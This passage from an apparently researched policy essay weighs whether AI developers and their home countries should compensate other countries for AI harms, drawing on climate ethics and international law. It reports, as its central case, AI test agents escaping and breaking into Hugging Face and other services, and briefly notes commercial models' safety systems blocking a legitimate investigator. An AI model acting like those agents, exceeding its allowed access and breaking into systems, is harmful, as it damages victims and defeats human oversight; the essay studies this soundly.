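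The direct damage was limited. The agents gained access to some of Hugging Face's internal datasets and several credentials its services used, according to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026). The company found no tampering with its public models. It later established that the agents had accessed five customer datasets, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). Forlini's *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (2026) reported that the agents also broke into four accounts at four other online services. One victim was a customer of Modal, a cloud computing company whose own infrastructure stayed intact.

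Hugging Face had to rebuild the affected machines, replace credentials and hire outside investigators. It could probably put a price on most of that work. It also advised its users to replace their access tokens, the digital keys to their accounts. If 100,000 users each spent ten minutes doing so, they would lose nearly 17,000 hours in total, spread over many countries. Hardly anyone would file a claim for ten minutes, so a scheme that relied on individual claims would leave most of that time uncompensated.

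Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, asked OpenAI for the full records of what the agents had done, and for $100 million worth of computing power so that the Hugging Face community could build cyber defences. OpenAI had agreed to neither request by 27 July, according to *Hugging Face wants $100mn of compute from OpenAI* (Constantin, 2026). Delangue asked for resources for future defence and did not ask OpenAI to pay for repairs, so the $100 million should not be read as an estimate of Hugging Face's loss.

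The agents that broke into Hugging Face were hard to trace to a lab. Hugging Face had a log of more than 17,000 of their actions and a staff of AI specialists, but when it disclosed the break-in on 16 July it did not know which model was responsible. OpenAI did not know either, and contacted Hugging Face on 17 July as a worried customer. It found evidence on 20 July that its own agents were responsible and said so publicly the next day. A bank with an ordinary security team would have had little chance of identifying the lab by itself. Even a good compensation rule would therefore fail victims if labs did not keep records, search them and admit responsibility.

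Some victims may also struggle to get help from the labs' products. Hugging Face first tried to analyse the attack with leading commercial models, but their safety systems blocked the requests because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. The company switched to a model from the Chinese firm Z.ai that is open-weight, meaning anybody can download and run it. Many of the countries with few incident response teams would lack the computers and skills that Hugging Face needed to do this.

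OpenAI both developed and deployed the agents in this case, and no human attacker directed them. That makes responsibility unusually simple to assign, though weaknesses at other companies also helped the agents. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in November. In the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, Bonta called the attack "entirely foreseeable", given that OpenAI had tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment. OpenAI responded that the case targets a problem faced by "every major AI lab", according to The Straits Times' *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* (2026). If that is true, it is at least as good a reason to create a common fund as it is to excuse OpenAI.

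California is seeking court orders, civil penalties of up to $2,500 per violation for each defendant, the return of improperly obtained money and the surrender of any profits from the alleged violations. None of these is a direct claim for Hugging Face's repair costs, so a government can punish a lab without fully compensating its victims.

A criminal might use an American AI model to find a flaw in a European company's software, then attack a Kenyan hospital that had failed to update that software. The model's developer, the criminal, the software company and the hospital would all have contributed to the loss, but only the criminal would have intended it. If the criminal had downloaded an open-weight model, the developer might have no record of the attack.

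### The cost of replacing cryptography sooner

On 5 December 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI announced in a joint statement (Anthropic, 2026) that researchers testing unreleased models had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies did not consider the weaknesses an immediate threat to the public. The weaknesses do not affect the newer "post-quantum" standards that NIST, the US standards agency, adopted to resist future quantum computers. Both companies still moved up their own switch to post-quantum cryptography from several years away to the first half of 2027, and they supported the US government's call for others to move faster.

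Threats to encryption can cost countries money even if nobody is attacked. A country that planned to replace the cryptography in its tax offices, banks and identity cards in the 2030s may now have to do it in the 2020s. Caputo, Pantazi and Kay (2026) reported in *The world is not ending* that a week of conflicting warnings about encryption had also unsettled markets.

The country would have had to replace most of these systems eventually, so its loss is the extra cost of hurrying. Suppose the work costs $100 million and the country does it in 2028 instead of 2033. At an interest rate of 5 per cent, $100 million in 2033 is worth about $71 million in 2026, while $100 million in 2028 is worth about $91 million. Doing the work five years early therefore costs about $20 million in today's money. If hurrying also makes the work 20 per cent more expensive, the total extra cost is about $38 million.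 A claim for the full $100 million would be far too high in either case.

It is doubtful that the labs caused even this smaller loss. The weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics and, as Anthropic pointed out, have always existed. Whoever finds an existing flaw does not usually have to pay for its repair. Somebody else could have found these weaknesses and kept quiet. The statement also cited the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser, who has argued that slowing legitimate research would not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries. The labs restricted access to the findings, withheld their methods and gave defenders time to prepare.

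Comparing AI labs to a surveyor understates their responsibility, because surveyors do not make cracks easier to exploit. A security weakness does little harm if no one can find it, and AI developers are building systems that can. Fixing these weaknesses is urgent partly because other labs' models may soon find them too, and Anthropic and OpenAI are among the firms driving that progress. An exposed country could argue that it is paying to protect itself against the industry's products, whoever found a particular weakness.

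That argument has some force against frontier developers as a group, but it only weakly supports the claim that these two companies caused a loss by reporting what they found. A rule that made them pay would punish them for disclosing the weakness and spare a lab that found the same one and told no one. Help with the cost of switching would fit better under benefit sharing or aid.

A separate complaint is that some governments learned about the weaknesses later than others. The companies told the US government first and consulted it on what to disclose and when. There are good security reasons for telling few people at the start, but doing so gave the developer country more time to prepare. No attack is known to have exploited a weakness while the labs were keeping it from a government elsewhere. If a government could show that this had happened to it, its claim would be much stronger than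 a claim for the cost of an upgrade.

### Catastrophic risk

AI might also cause a disaster that kills many people or disables systems that whole countries depend on. Such a disaster could start with a developer that trains a dangerous model or runs it with weak safeguards. Competing labs may have pushed the developer to hurry, its home government may have failed to stop it, and a terrorist may have used the model to do harm.

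The scientific evidence supports taking the risk seriously but doesn't establish how large it is. Yoshua Bengio, who co-chairs the UN's scientific panel, said in July 2026 that science cannot currently guarantee that increasingly capable AI will not cause catastrophic harm (Xinhua, *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance*, 2026). After the Hugging Face break-in, he said that three conditions for losing control had come together in a real system: a misaligned goal, the capability to pursue it and an environment that allowed it (Global Issues, *UN panel calls for stronger safeguards as AI agents advance*, 2026). One of the investigators of the break-in, writing in a personal capacity on the blog Planned Obsolescence, called it "a major warning shot". But the break-in damaged a few companies, which is far less than a catastrophe, and it isn't enough to estimate how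 likely a catastrophe is.

A risk can be a burden even if the accident never happens. Homeowners pay for fire insurance even in years without a fire, because the insurer still carries the risk. People whom an AI developer exposes to danger also carry a risk, but nobody pays them a premium for it.

Suppose frontier AI gives each of Barbados's 280,000 people a 1 in 100,000 chance of dying in an AI disaster this year. The expected number of deaths is 2.8. Governments often value reductions in such risks by looking at how much people will pay for a slightly lower chance of dying, or how much extra salary they demand for a slightly higher one. At $2 million per expected death, the risk costs Barbados $5.6 million a year, or $20 per person. The cost would be $2,000 per person if the chance were 1 in 1,000, and 20 cents if it were 1 in 10 million. No one knows which of these chances is closest to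 the truth, so the calculation shows why there is a cost but cannot be used to set a reliable bill.

Consent matters because it normally determines how much people are paid to accept a risk. A miner who takes a dangerous job for extra pay could at least have refused it. Barbadians have had no chance to refuse the risks of AI developed abroad, so nobody knows what payment, if any, they would have accepted.

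Philosophers disagree about whether exposing someone to a risk harms them if nothing comes of it. Claire Finkelstein's *Is Risk a Harm?* (2003) argues that it does, while Stephen Perry's *Risk, Harm, and Responsibility* (1995) argues that it does not. The economic argument does not depend on who is right, because people will pay to avoid a danger either way. A more practical objection is that everyone imposes small risks on everyone else, and life would stop if we needed consent for all of them. Drivers endanger pedestrians, for example. But most drivers are also pedestrians at times, and they share roads, laws and insurance with the people they endanger, whereas Barbados does not impose a comparable AI risk on California. Barbados does gain from AI, perhaps by more than $20 per person, and a developer could fairly ask for that gain to be taken into account.

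Paying compensation afterwards may be good enough for ordinary accidents, but it may be impossible after a catastrophe. The dead cannot receive money, and if whole families die there may be no heirs. The developer may not survive either. The world produces goods and services worth more than $110 trillion a year, so a disaster that cost a tenth of that would leave a bill of over $11 trillion, which no AI firm could pay. The developer's home state might have suffered the same disaster, and the courts and banks needed to pay claims might have stopped working.

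Tran notes that private insurers cover nuclear accidents only up to a ceiling, and that states often have to cover losses above it. Even that arrangement assumes a solvent state remains. For the worst AI risks, money can help only if somebody collects it beforehand and spends it on prevention or preparation.

### Which losses can be measured and traced

Tran sorts cross-border AI risks by complexity and how long it takes to respond to them. Losses with identifiable victims and a short time horizon are the easiest to insure, while diffuse losses that build up over many years are the hardest. The ranking below instead orders harms by how easily someone could measure the loss and trace it to a developer, starting with the easiest. It does not reflect severity.

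| Rank | Harm | Measuring the loss | Tracing it to a developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Break-in by a lab's own agents | Mostly possible from repair bills and lost business | Possible if the lab keeps records and discloses them |
| 2 | Bad advice or a false statement that hurts a known person | Possible, though injury and reputation are hard to price | The model is often known, but a local firm may share responsibility |
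| 3 | Earlier replacement of cryptography | Roughly possible, as the extra cost of hurrying | The discoverers are known, but they did not create the weaknesses |
| 4 | Election misinformation | Changed votes are uncertain and have no market price | Often impossible, since many models or people could have written it |
| 5 | Catastrophic risk before any accident | No agreed probability | Possible only for frontier developers as a group |

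Catastrophic risk ranks fifth because estimates of its cost can differ by a factor of 10,000, and no accident has yet happened that could narrow them. It is close to fourth place because everyone knows roughly which firms create it, whereas the source of an election rumour may never come to light. First place depends on identifying who caused the harm. If OpenAI had not searched its own records, Hugging Face would have had a well-documented loss but no one to claim compensation from.

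## Whether developers and their home countries owe anything

Identifying the developer whose AI agent broke into a bank does not settle whether that developer should pay for the damage. Philosophers have spent decades on a similar question about climate change. According to *Allocating the Burdens of Climate Action*, they have largely converged on three principles for who should pay: those who caused the problem, those who benefited from it, and those who can best afford it. For AI, a fourth ground carries particular weight, which is that people who put others at risk without asking them owe them something.

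Three cases can test these grounds. The first is the Bridgetown call centre that lost $10 million a year in work to a cheaper American AI service. The second is the Barbadian bank that spent $4 million restoring its records after a lab's agent broke in. In the third, somebody uses an American model to make a deepfake, a convincing fake recording, of a Barbadian candidate admitting to taking bribes. It spreads two days before the election, and the candidate narrowly loses.

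### Those who cause the harm

1. Whoever harms other people should bear the cost.
2. Frontier AI developers harm people in exposed countries.
3. Therefore, developers should bear the cost of that harm.

In *Global environment and international inequality* (1999), Shue compared this principle to the rule that children should clean up their own mess. The rule discourages messes, and it is fair because without it one person benefits while another cleans up. Shue concluded that people who have had costs forced on them may demand that those responsible take on extra burdens, at least enough to cancel out the unfair advantage they gained.

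This argument applies well to the hacked bank. It would be fair to charge the lab for the repairs even if it had no idea its agent would hack the bank, but unfair to charge it triple damages for an accident it could not have foreseen. On Shue's account, a lab that objects to paying for the repairs because it didn't know is confusing responsibility with punishment.

Caney (2010) thinks this is too harsh in *Climate change and the duties of the advantaged*. Suppose treading on a certain spot hurts people on the other side of the world, and nobody could have known. Making the walker pay for all the harm seems unfair, unless the walker gained by treading there. Caney would make people who were excusably ignorant pay only as much as they gained. If the lab earned $1 million from its agent's work, it would owe the bank $4 million on Shue's view and $1 million on Caney's.

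AI labs, however, will find it hard to claim excusable ignorance. Miller (2009), in *Global Justice and Climate Change*, suggests that the risk of global warming became common knowledge around 1985, and argues that countries that kept emitting after the need for an agreement was clear should bear more of the cost. Warnings about AI came early, some of them from the developers. The heads of Anthropic and OpenAI asked the UN to regulate AI two months after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. A lab whose agent now hacks a bank resembles a country that kept emitting after 1985, so Caney's cap would not protect it.

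The call centre's claim is much weaker. The AI company did cause the call centre's loss, but the first premise is too broad if it covers every loss one firm causes another. The call centre had no right to the Canadian insurer's business, only to a fair chance of winning it. It may well have won the contract by being cheaper than a call centre in Canada, and few people would say Barbados owes money to the Canadians who lost their jobs. A rule that made AI firms compensate their rivals would have to apply to the Barbadian call centre too.

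One reply is that the competition has to be fair. If the AI company trained its service on recordings of the call centre's staff without permission, or sold at a loss to bankrupt its rivals and then raise prices, the call centre could fairly complain about how it lost. A low introductory price alone would not justify a complaint, since many honest firms start with one. Another reply is that AI could destroy a whole industry within a few years, leaving its workers with no other jobs to move to. That is a strong reason for somebody to help them, but it doesn't show that the AI company wronged them. Governments often help workers who lose their jobs to imports, and they don't charge the foreign exporters for that help.

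In the deepfake case, several parties share the blame, which *Governing AI Agents* (2025) calls the "many hands problem". The forger wanted to deceive voters, a social media platform spread the recording, and the developer made it easy to produce. Users of AI can also be at fault. *AI and Consumer Rights in India Working Paper* (2026) asks whether responsibility should fall on the bank that used an AI system, the company that made it or the company that gave it access. If the Barbadian bank had hired the agent itself and carelessly given it full control of its records, the bank would deserve much of the blame.

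Sharing the blame reduces what the developer owes but doesn't cancel it. If rerunning the election costs $2 million and the developer is 10 per cent responsible, it owes $200,000. But the 10 per cent figure would be hard to defend, and Miller allows that a duty to repair damage can lapse when the causal link is very indirect. A developer could reasonably use that defence if the forger had to work hard to evade its safeguards, but not if its model fakes politicians' voices on request.

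### Those who benefit

1. People who benefit from an activity that harms others should help pay for the harm, up to the amount they gained.
2. AI firms and their home countries benefit from AI, which harms people in exposed countries.
3. Therefore, AI firms and their home countries should help pay.

This argument applies to taxpayers in developer countries, who can object that they never decided to build AI. Miller responds to the same objection about emissions by pointing out that people inherit wealth and institutions from their nation that they did nothing to create. If they claim those benefits as members, he argues, they should accept the burdens that came with them. Miller bases the duty on national membership rather than on what a state did, partly because people in undemocratic states have no control over policy. The argument would therefore apply to Chinese citizens as well as American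 ones.

The argument that countries should pay because they benefited works less well for AI than for the Industrial Revolution, because AI has not yet had time to make whole nations rich. Much of the gain so far has gone to shareholders and highly paid staff, and a retired bus driver in Ohio may have received very little. Tran warns that state-funded compensation can leave the public covering the losses while firms keep the profits. Few scholars support entirely state-funded schemes, except where governments are closely involved in the risky activity or benefit directly from it. It seems fairer for the firms to pay first, and for taxpayers to pay only to the extent that their government helped create the risk or collected revenue from it.

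The principle can also require unexpected parties to pay. Suppose the AI company earns a $1 million profit on the call centre work and pays $200,000 of that in tax. The insurer saves $7 million, so Canada would owe most of the compensation. In the deepfake case, the main beneficiary is the rival candidate, while the developer may have earned $20 from the forger's subscription.

Benefiting from someone's loss does not by itself create a debt. If a hurricane destroys a supermarket, the one across the road gains customers but owes its rival nothing. A debt requires something wrong with how the loss came about, so the call centre cannot use this argument to claim compensation for losses from fair competition.

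One objection to compensation is that exposed countries also gain from AI and often choose to buy it. Shue answers a similar objection about industrialisation by arguing that poor countries have mostly had to pay for the benefits they received, so those benefits do not make up for the damage. Similarly, a hospital that buys electricity can still complain about the power station's smoke.

This reply is weaker for AI. Anyone can download an open-weight model for free, and a $5 tutor that gives a child an extra year's worth of mathematics is worth far more than its price. Miller would count large benefits to the wider community against a duty to repair. But the people who gain are often not the people who lose. A Barbadian student's free tutor does not compensate the hacked bank, and the student cannot consent to the hack on the bank's behalf. The benefits are a good answer to a claim that AI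 has made Barbados as a whole worse off, but not to the bank's claim for its own losses.

### Those who can afford it

1. When people have to deal with a serious problem together, those with the most resources should normally contribute the most.
2. AI's harm to exposed countries is such a problem, and AI firms and their home countries have some of the most resources.
3. Therefore, they should contribute the most.

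Shue illustrates the first premise with three people who earn $9,000, $3,000 and $900 a year. If each pays a third, the richest pays $3,000 and the poorest only $300. But that leaves the poorest with $600, which is not enough if surviving where they live costs $750 a year. The richer two can easily afford a third, so they should pay at a higher rate than the poorest.

Caney argues that the rich should pay for some harms that are not their fault. Somebody will bear a burden they did not cause whether the rich pay, the poor pay, or nobody acts and the victims bear the loss. Caney thinks the rich have the least reason to complain. He applies this principle to costs that the people who caused them cannot or should not cover, such as the costs of emissions by people who have since died. With AI, it could cover victims of a forger whom nobody can find or a lab that has gone bankrupt.

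Basing the duty on ability to pay avoids the argument about competition. A call centre worker who cannot feed her children has a claim to help however she lost her job. But she would have the same claim if a hurricane had destroyed the building, so the principle supports aid rather than compensation. It does not single out AI developers either. Norway builds no frontier AI but would have to contribute because it is rich, and Barbados, as a high-income country, might have to pay rather than receive. Caney would ask more of people whose wealth came from the harmful activity than of others who are equally rich, which partly restores the connection to AI.

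In *Legal Infrastructure for Inclusive Tech Development*, Effoduh, Eze and Ufot (2024) argue that closing the gap in AI between rich and poor countries is a duty of international cooperation rather than charity. They base this on the International Covenant on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights, which the United States has signed but never ratified. Their argument concerns a fair share of AI's benefits and does not depend on proving harm. Miller thinks that people who really mean that rich countries should pay because they can afford it should say so instead of presenting it as a claim about past responsibility, which is good advice for advocates of AI compensation too.

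### Those who impose risk without consent

1. Whoever exposes others to a serious risk for their own gain, without their consent, owes them something.
2. Frontier AI developers expose people in exposed countries to serious risks without their consent.
3. Therefore, developers owe them something, even if no accident has happened yet.

Shue's principle about imposed costs already includes consent. Shue also argues that someone who makes a mess and expects others to deal with it treats them as servants rather than equals. A lab does the same when it takes the profits from a dangerous system and leaves foreigners to prepare for the accidents.

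Suppose 1,000 banks each have a 1 in 1,000 chance of losing $4 million this year to a hack by a lab's agent. The labs could pay every bank $4,000 for bearing the risk, or pay $4 million to any bank that an agent hacks. The expected cost is $4 million either way. But doing both would compensate the banks twice, so a scheme has to choose between paying for risk and paying for harm.

This argument only weakly supports compensating the call centre, because every business accepts the risk that a rival will do better. The case for compensating the candidate is slightly stronger, but forgers could fake recordings before modern AI, so the developer is responsible only for the extra risk that its model created.

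A developer could reasonably tell a ministry whose own AI system goes wrong that its country consented to the risk by allowing AI products into its market. That argument does not apply to a bank that never bought anything and had no way to refuse the risk.

The argument leaves unclear what developers owe, and money may not be the best answer. Someone whose neighbour stores explosives would usually rather the neighbour removed them than paid for the danger. The argument therefore supports safety testing and giving countries at risk a say in decisions at least as strongly as it supports payments. Payment makes most sense for the risk that remains after developers have taken reasonable precautions.

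### Whether the winners could pay the losers

In 1939, the economists Nicholas Kaldor and John Hicks proposed a compensation test for changes that help some people and hurt others. A change passes if the winners could fully compensate the losers and still be better off.

In the call centre case, the insurer saves $7 million and the AI company makes $1 million in profit, so the winners gain $8 million. If the people who lived off the call centre's $10 million find other work worth $6 million, they lose $4 million. The winners could compensate them and still have $4 million, so the change passes. If they find no other work, they lose $10 million, which is more than the winners gain, so the change fails.

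The winners do not actually have to pay anyone for a change to pass. A common defence of this is that people who lose from one change will gain from another, so everyone gains over time. That is plausible within a large country with many industries, but less so for a small country that sells services AI can replace and never hosts the firms that profit from it.

Jackson and Kanik (2026), in *The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI*, study how taxes could turn the ability of AI's winners to compensate its losers into actual compensation. They look for a Pareto improvement, a change that makes some people better off and nobody worse off. In their model, some workers compete with AI, such as customer service staff, and others build it, such as machine learning engineers. Employers can use either AI or customer service staff for the same tasks, so those workers' wages fall as AI gets cheaper. Engineers'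 wages rise because AI firms and other employers compete to hire them. A third group, including doctors and teachers, gains in line with the economy, so the tax analysis leaves it out.

In a simple version of the model, there are as many customer service workers as engineers, only engineers build AI, and each group earns 50 of a total income of 100 before AI. Let A be the productivity of AI, with A = 1 when employers first find it worth using. Customer service workers as a group then earn 50/√A, and engineers as a group earn 50 × √A.

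| Productivity of AI (A) | Customer service workers' income | Engineers' income | Total income | Tax on engineers needed to bring the workers back to 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 50 | 100 | 0% |
| 4 | 25 | 100 | 125 | 25% |
| 16 | 12.5 | 200 | 212.5 | 19% |

When AI is four times as productive, a 25 per cent tax on engineers raises 25. That brings the customer service workers back to 50 and leaves the engineers with 75, which is still much more than they started with. After that the required tax rate falls, because engineers' incomes grow faster than the workers' losses.

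Jackson and Kanik assume that one government can tax the winners and pay the losers. Suppose instead that all the engineers live in the United States and all the customer service workers in an exposed country. With A at 4, American income has doubled and the exposed country's income has halved. Its government can tax only the remaining 25, which belongs to the people it wants to help. The United States could send 25 and still be 50 per cent richer than before, but its voters would be richer still if it sent nothing. The two countries would therefore need an agreement to do what a single government could do with an ordinary tax. *'The Polluter Pays'*, by Butt, describes a similar setting for pollution that one community inflicts on another, in which sovereign states have extremely limited ways of redistributing money between them.

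Compensation across borders can also be hard to fund. In the model, taxing wages does no damage because people work the same amount whatever the tax. In reality, engineers and AI firms might move to a country outside the agreement. Taxing only AI firms' profits would also raise too little at first. In Jackson and Kanik's example with a single AI firm, its profits do not cover the workers' losses until AI is nearly six times as productive as when employers first adopted it. Until then, others must also pay, such as the engineers or the owners of scarce computing equipment.

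The gains are large enough that developer countries could afford to pay, so they can't easily refuse on the grounds that compensation would leave them worse off than before AI. But this doesn't mean that they owe the exposed country for its loss. For lost contracts, the objection about fair competition still applies, and the case for a transfer rests on need or on sharing the benefits.

If the United States did send the 25, the exposed country's government might spend it on a motorway or steal it instead of passing it on to the customer service workers. This is a serious objection to paying governments, but it does not entitle a debtor to keep the money. A lab that owes a bank $4 million can pay the bank directly, but the people an outsourcing firm would have hired without AI are hard to identify. A public fund for training or cash benefits may be the only way to help them, though some of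 its money will go to people who lost nothing.

### Common but differentiated responsibilities

The 1992 UN climate convention says countries should protect the climate according to their "common but differentiated responsibilities and respective capabilities". All states share the duty, but those that contributed more to the problem or can afford more must do more. The phrase combines the arguments from harm and from ability to pay but leaves open how much weight each should have.

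In July 2026, two networks of civil society groups from developing countries, the Global Digital Justice Forum and the Global South Alliance, called for the same principle in international AI cooperation. They argue in the *Joint Statement issued by the Global Digital Justice Forum* (CIPESA, 2026) that rules on trade, tax and intellectual property move wealth from the South to the North and hold back AI in developing countries. They ask for global commitments to pay for locally led AI infrastructure and models in the South.

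This is a demand for benefit sharing, although past harm is part of the reason for it. In its submission that May, *Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026), the Global Digital Justice Forum based the principle on solidarity and on the need to redress the damage that the digital economy has done to the South. It separately asked for rules on corporate liability. Neither document proposes a payment for each lost job or hacked bank.

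The July statement also challenges the idea that exposed countries had no part in building AI. It says that people in the South label training data for low pay and supply minerals, energy, land and water. If so, some of them are underpaid contributors. But any claim a data worker in Nairobi has to better pay is mainly against the companies that bought the work, and it doesn't depend on whether AI ever harms Kenya.

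AI's short history makes the climate principle easier to apply to AI in one way. Many of the people who caused early emissions are dead and could not have known the consequences. Miller and Caney both discuss at length whether anyone alive should pay for those emissions. The main AI developers still exist and know about the risks.

It is harder to say how much each country has contributed. A tonne of carbon dioxide has the same effect on the climate wherever it comes from, but AI has no equivalent unit. Website visits are one possible measure. *Southern civil society groups call for fair AI governance* (Lean, 2026) cites an analysis by the research organisation RAND, which found that American language models received about 93 per cent of visits in August 2025 and Chinese ones about 6 per cent. Splitting a bill that way would favour China, because people can run Chinese open-weight models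 without visiting a website. It would also charge countries according to how popular their models are, which is a poor measure of harm.

Most AI harms also do not build up the way emissions do in the atmosphere. Miller discusses philosopher Joseph Chan's example of two groups that cross a ravine on a fallen tree. One group has used it for trade for years, and the other only occasionally, to get medical help. When the second group starts trading too, the tree turns out to have weakened and needs replacing. Chan thinks the first group should pay more for a new bridge. Miller disagrees unless each earlier crossing helped to weaken the tree. When an AI agent hacks a bank, that one agent does the damage and its developer can pay. Deepfakes may be more like the crossings, since thousands of them could together make people stop trusting genuine recordings, with no single fake doing much of the damage.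 The climate principle is most useful for shared harms of that kind.

Unlike emissions, which are an unwanted by-product, AI is something most countries want more of. *China AI summit hears Global South needs equal access* (Chen, 2026) reports that delegates at the World AI Conference in Shanghai heard in July 2026 that the Global South needs equal access to AI. *What Non-Western Governments Said About AI at the UN* (Jahangir and Hendrix, 2026) reports that governments asked in September for more access and a greater role in making the rules. Pakistan supported slowing frontier AI but warned that "pacing must not become a new form of gatekeeping". A principle that only made developers do less could leave these countries with less of the access they are asking for.

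Copying the climate convention's division of countries would be a mistake. The convention lists the industrialised countries that must do more, and China is not among them. Legal Planet's *Should China Pay Climate Reparations* (2022) found that nearly all the arguments for climate reparations imply that the United States owes them, but that for China the answer is "yes", "no" or "maybe" depending on the argument. In AI, China is plainly a developer country. Its people are still much poorer on average than Americans, which is a reason for it to pay at a lower rate than the United States, but not for it to be exempt when a Chinese lab's AI agent breaks into a bank's systems.

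## Proving cause and claiming under international law

A lab may in fairness owe a hacked bank money that the bank has no way to collect. To win a legal claim, the bank or its government must show that someone broke a legal duty, that the law recognises the loss, and that the breach caused it. It also needs a court with power over the defendant and a judgment it can enforce. Barbados could claim against the United States for failing to control the lab, but that claim would probably fail because no court could hear it without American consent. The bank could also sue the lab itself, and that suit has better prospects, at least for the cost of repairs.

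### A state's duty to control what happens on its territory

International law requires every state to take reasonable care that activities on its territory do not seriously harm other countries, but it does not hold the United States responsible for everything American companies do.

The classic case is the Trail Smelter arbitration, which the United States brought against Canada because fumes from a privately owned smelter in British Columbia had damaged crops and trees in Washington State. In 1941 the tribunal held Canada responsible. It ruled that no state may let anyone use its territory in a way that causes serious injury by fumes in another state, if there is clear and convincing evidence of the injury.

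The International Court of Justice applied a wider version of this duty in the 1949 Corfu Channel case. Mines in Albanian waters had damaged two British warships, and the court held Albania responsible because it must have known about the mines and gave no warning. This version is more useful for AI because it is not limited to environmental harm and so could apply to a hacked bank. But it covers only dangers a state knows about, and the US government may not know that a lab is running a dangerous test. Governments at the UN have endorsed a similar duty for cyberattacks since 2015 as a voluntary norm, but they disagree about whether it is also binding law.

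Lawyers call the required level of care due diligence. The International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, explained it in its *Draft articles on Prevention of Transboundary Harm from Hazardous Activities, with commentaries* (2001). A state that takes proper care has done its duty even if harm occurs. As an example of a state falling short, the commission cites Switzerland, which acknowledged that it had failed to regulate its pharmaceutical industry adequately before the 1986 Sandoz accident polluted the Rhine.

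An older example is closer to AI. During the American Civil War, a private British shipyard built the *Alabama*, a warship that the Confederacy used against American shipping. Britain argued that it owed only the care a government ordinarily takes in its domestic affairs. The tribunal objected that a neutral country also had to amend its laws if they were too weak. By the same reasoning, the United States could not excuse itself by saying that no American law required labs to isolate their test agents.

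The International Court of Justice applied due diligence to climate change in its advisory opinion of 23 July 2025. It held that a state acts wrongfully when it fails to take due care, which includes failing to regulate private companies, but that emitting greenhouse gases is not wrongful in itself. Rich states must do more than poor ones, and no state may ignore plausible signs of a risk because the science is uncertain. The opinion is not binding and concerns the environment, but the court applied general rules on state responsibility.

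Barbados would therefore have to show that the United States fell short of this standard. Now that OpenAI's agents have broken into Hugging Face, no government with frontier labs can plausibly say it did not know that test agents might escape. If American officials did nothing about that risk and another lab's agent then hacked the Barbadian bank, Barbados would have a good argument. If they had required secure test environments and inspected them, and the agent got out anyway, the United States would have done its duty and would owe nothing for the same loss.

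### Physical harm and the losses that fall outside

The 2001 articles apply to lawful activities that risk causing significant harm in another country "through their physical consequences". Significant harm must be more than detectable, but it does not have to be serious. An activity qualifies if it is very likely to cause significant harm or if it has a small chance of causing a disaster, so frontier AI could qualify because of its catastrophic risks. The country where the activity takes place must then try to prevent the harm and consult the countries at risk, though they cannot veto the activity.

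The word "physical" excludes most of the AI harms that exposed countries worry about. The International Law Commission chose the word to keep the subject manageable, in particular by leaving out harm from states' monetary and socio-economic policies. The activity must have a physical quality, and the harm must result from that quality, as with a smelter and its fumes. The Bridgetown call centre lost its contract because it was undercut on price, so its loss falls outside the articles. The deepfake of the Barbadian candidate also falls outside them, because it worked by changing what voters believed.

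The hacked bank is a harder case. Barbados could argue that the agent ran on physical machines in California and altered physical disks in Bridgetown. The United States would answer that the damage came from the instructions the agent sent, not from any physical property of the machines. This answer fits the commission's wording better. If the agent had opened a dam and flooded a village, the harm would clearly be physical, but the United States could still dispute whether it came from a physical quality of the AI system.

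The commission's commentary explains the limit with the example of a weapons stockpile. The risk that the weapons will explode in storage counts as a consequence of storing them, but the possibility that somebody will fire them in a war does not. A criminal who uses an AI model to attack a hospital is like the army that fires the weapons, while an agent that escapes from its developer's own test is more like the explosion in storage. Even if the articles did cover harm done through computer code, they would probably cover accidents better than misuse.

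A loss that the articles do not cover may still fall under the wider duty from the Corfu Channel case. That duty could help the bank but not the call centre, because no general rule of international law forbids a country's firms from offering a cheaper service. The articles are also only a draft. Fourteen years after adopting them, the commission listed no treaty based on them in *Prevention of transboundary damage from hazardous activities* (2015).

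The commission then considered who should pay when a state has taken proper care and harm occurs anyway. The Centre for International Law's *2006 Draft Principles on the Allocation of Loss* (2006) recommends that each state make operators of hazardous activities liable without proof of fault and require them to carry insurance or other financial security. Where appropriate, the state should also require an industry-wide fund, and it should provide more money itself if these sources are not enough. Foreign victims should have remedies as good as those for local victims, and access to the information they need to make a claim.

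If these principles applied to the bank, the lab would have to pay the $4 million even if both it and the United States had been careful. If the lab went bankrupt, its insurer, an industry fund or the United States would have to pay. But the International Law Commission's *Draft principles on the allocation of loss* (2006) have the same physical limit as the articles and add trade policy to the list of exclusions. The principles are also not binding. The commission called the polluter-pays principle an essential component of its scheme, but the court held in 2025 that this principle does not apply directly between states unless a treaty provides for it.

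### The causal link

A state can break its duty without causing any damage, and a court can then order it to stop. To get money, the claimant has to show "a sufficiently direct and certain causal nexus" between the wrongful act and the injury. Some participants in the climate case told the court that nobody could prove such a link for climate change, and others asked the court to presume one. The court rejected both positions.

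It divided causation into two parts. A claimant has to show that climate change caused a particular event or trend, such as a heatwave, and then how much of the resulting damage is due to a particular state. Science can often establish the link to climate change, but the link to a state needs evidence in each case. Other causes do not by themselves excuse a state from paying. A court can divide the compensation among those responsible, and the victim can claim against one state alone.

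Barbados would have to link its loss to what the United States did wrong, not just to the lab. It might use the lab's records to prove that the lab's agent corrupted the bank's files, but it would still have to show that proper regulation would have prevented this. If the United States had carelessly failed to require isolated test environments, but the lab had built one anyway and the agent had escaped from it, Barbados would get no compensation, because the missing rule would have made no difference.

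The candidate's case needs a longer chain of causation. Better regulation would have had to make the model refuse the forger's request, the forger would have had to give up instead of using another model, and the recording would have had to change enough votes to decide the election. If each of these has an independent 50 per cent chance, the chance of all three is 12.5 per cent, which is far too low for the link to be sufficiently certain. The call centre has the clearest evidence of cause, because the insurer can confirm that it switched to save money, but nobody broke a duty by offering the lower price.

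### Why AI has no record like the one for carbon

Climate researchers can now estimate the damage from a single company's emissions. Callahan and Mankin (2025), in *Carbon majors and the scientific case for climate liability*, calculated that Chevron's emissions caused between $791 billion and $3.6 trillion in losses from extreme heat between 1991 and 2020. They used a climate model to compare the actual world with one without Chevron's emissions. This showed how much hotter those emissions had made the hottest days in each region, and they used past data on heat and economic growth to estimate the lost income.

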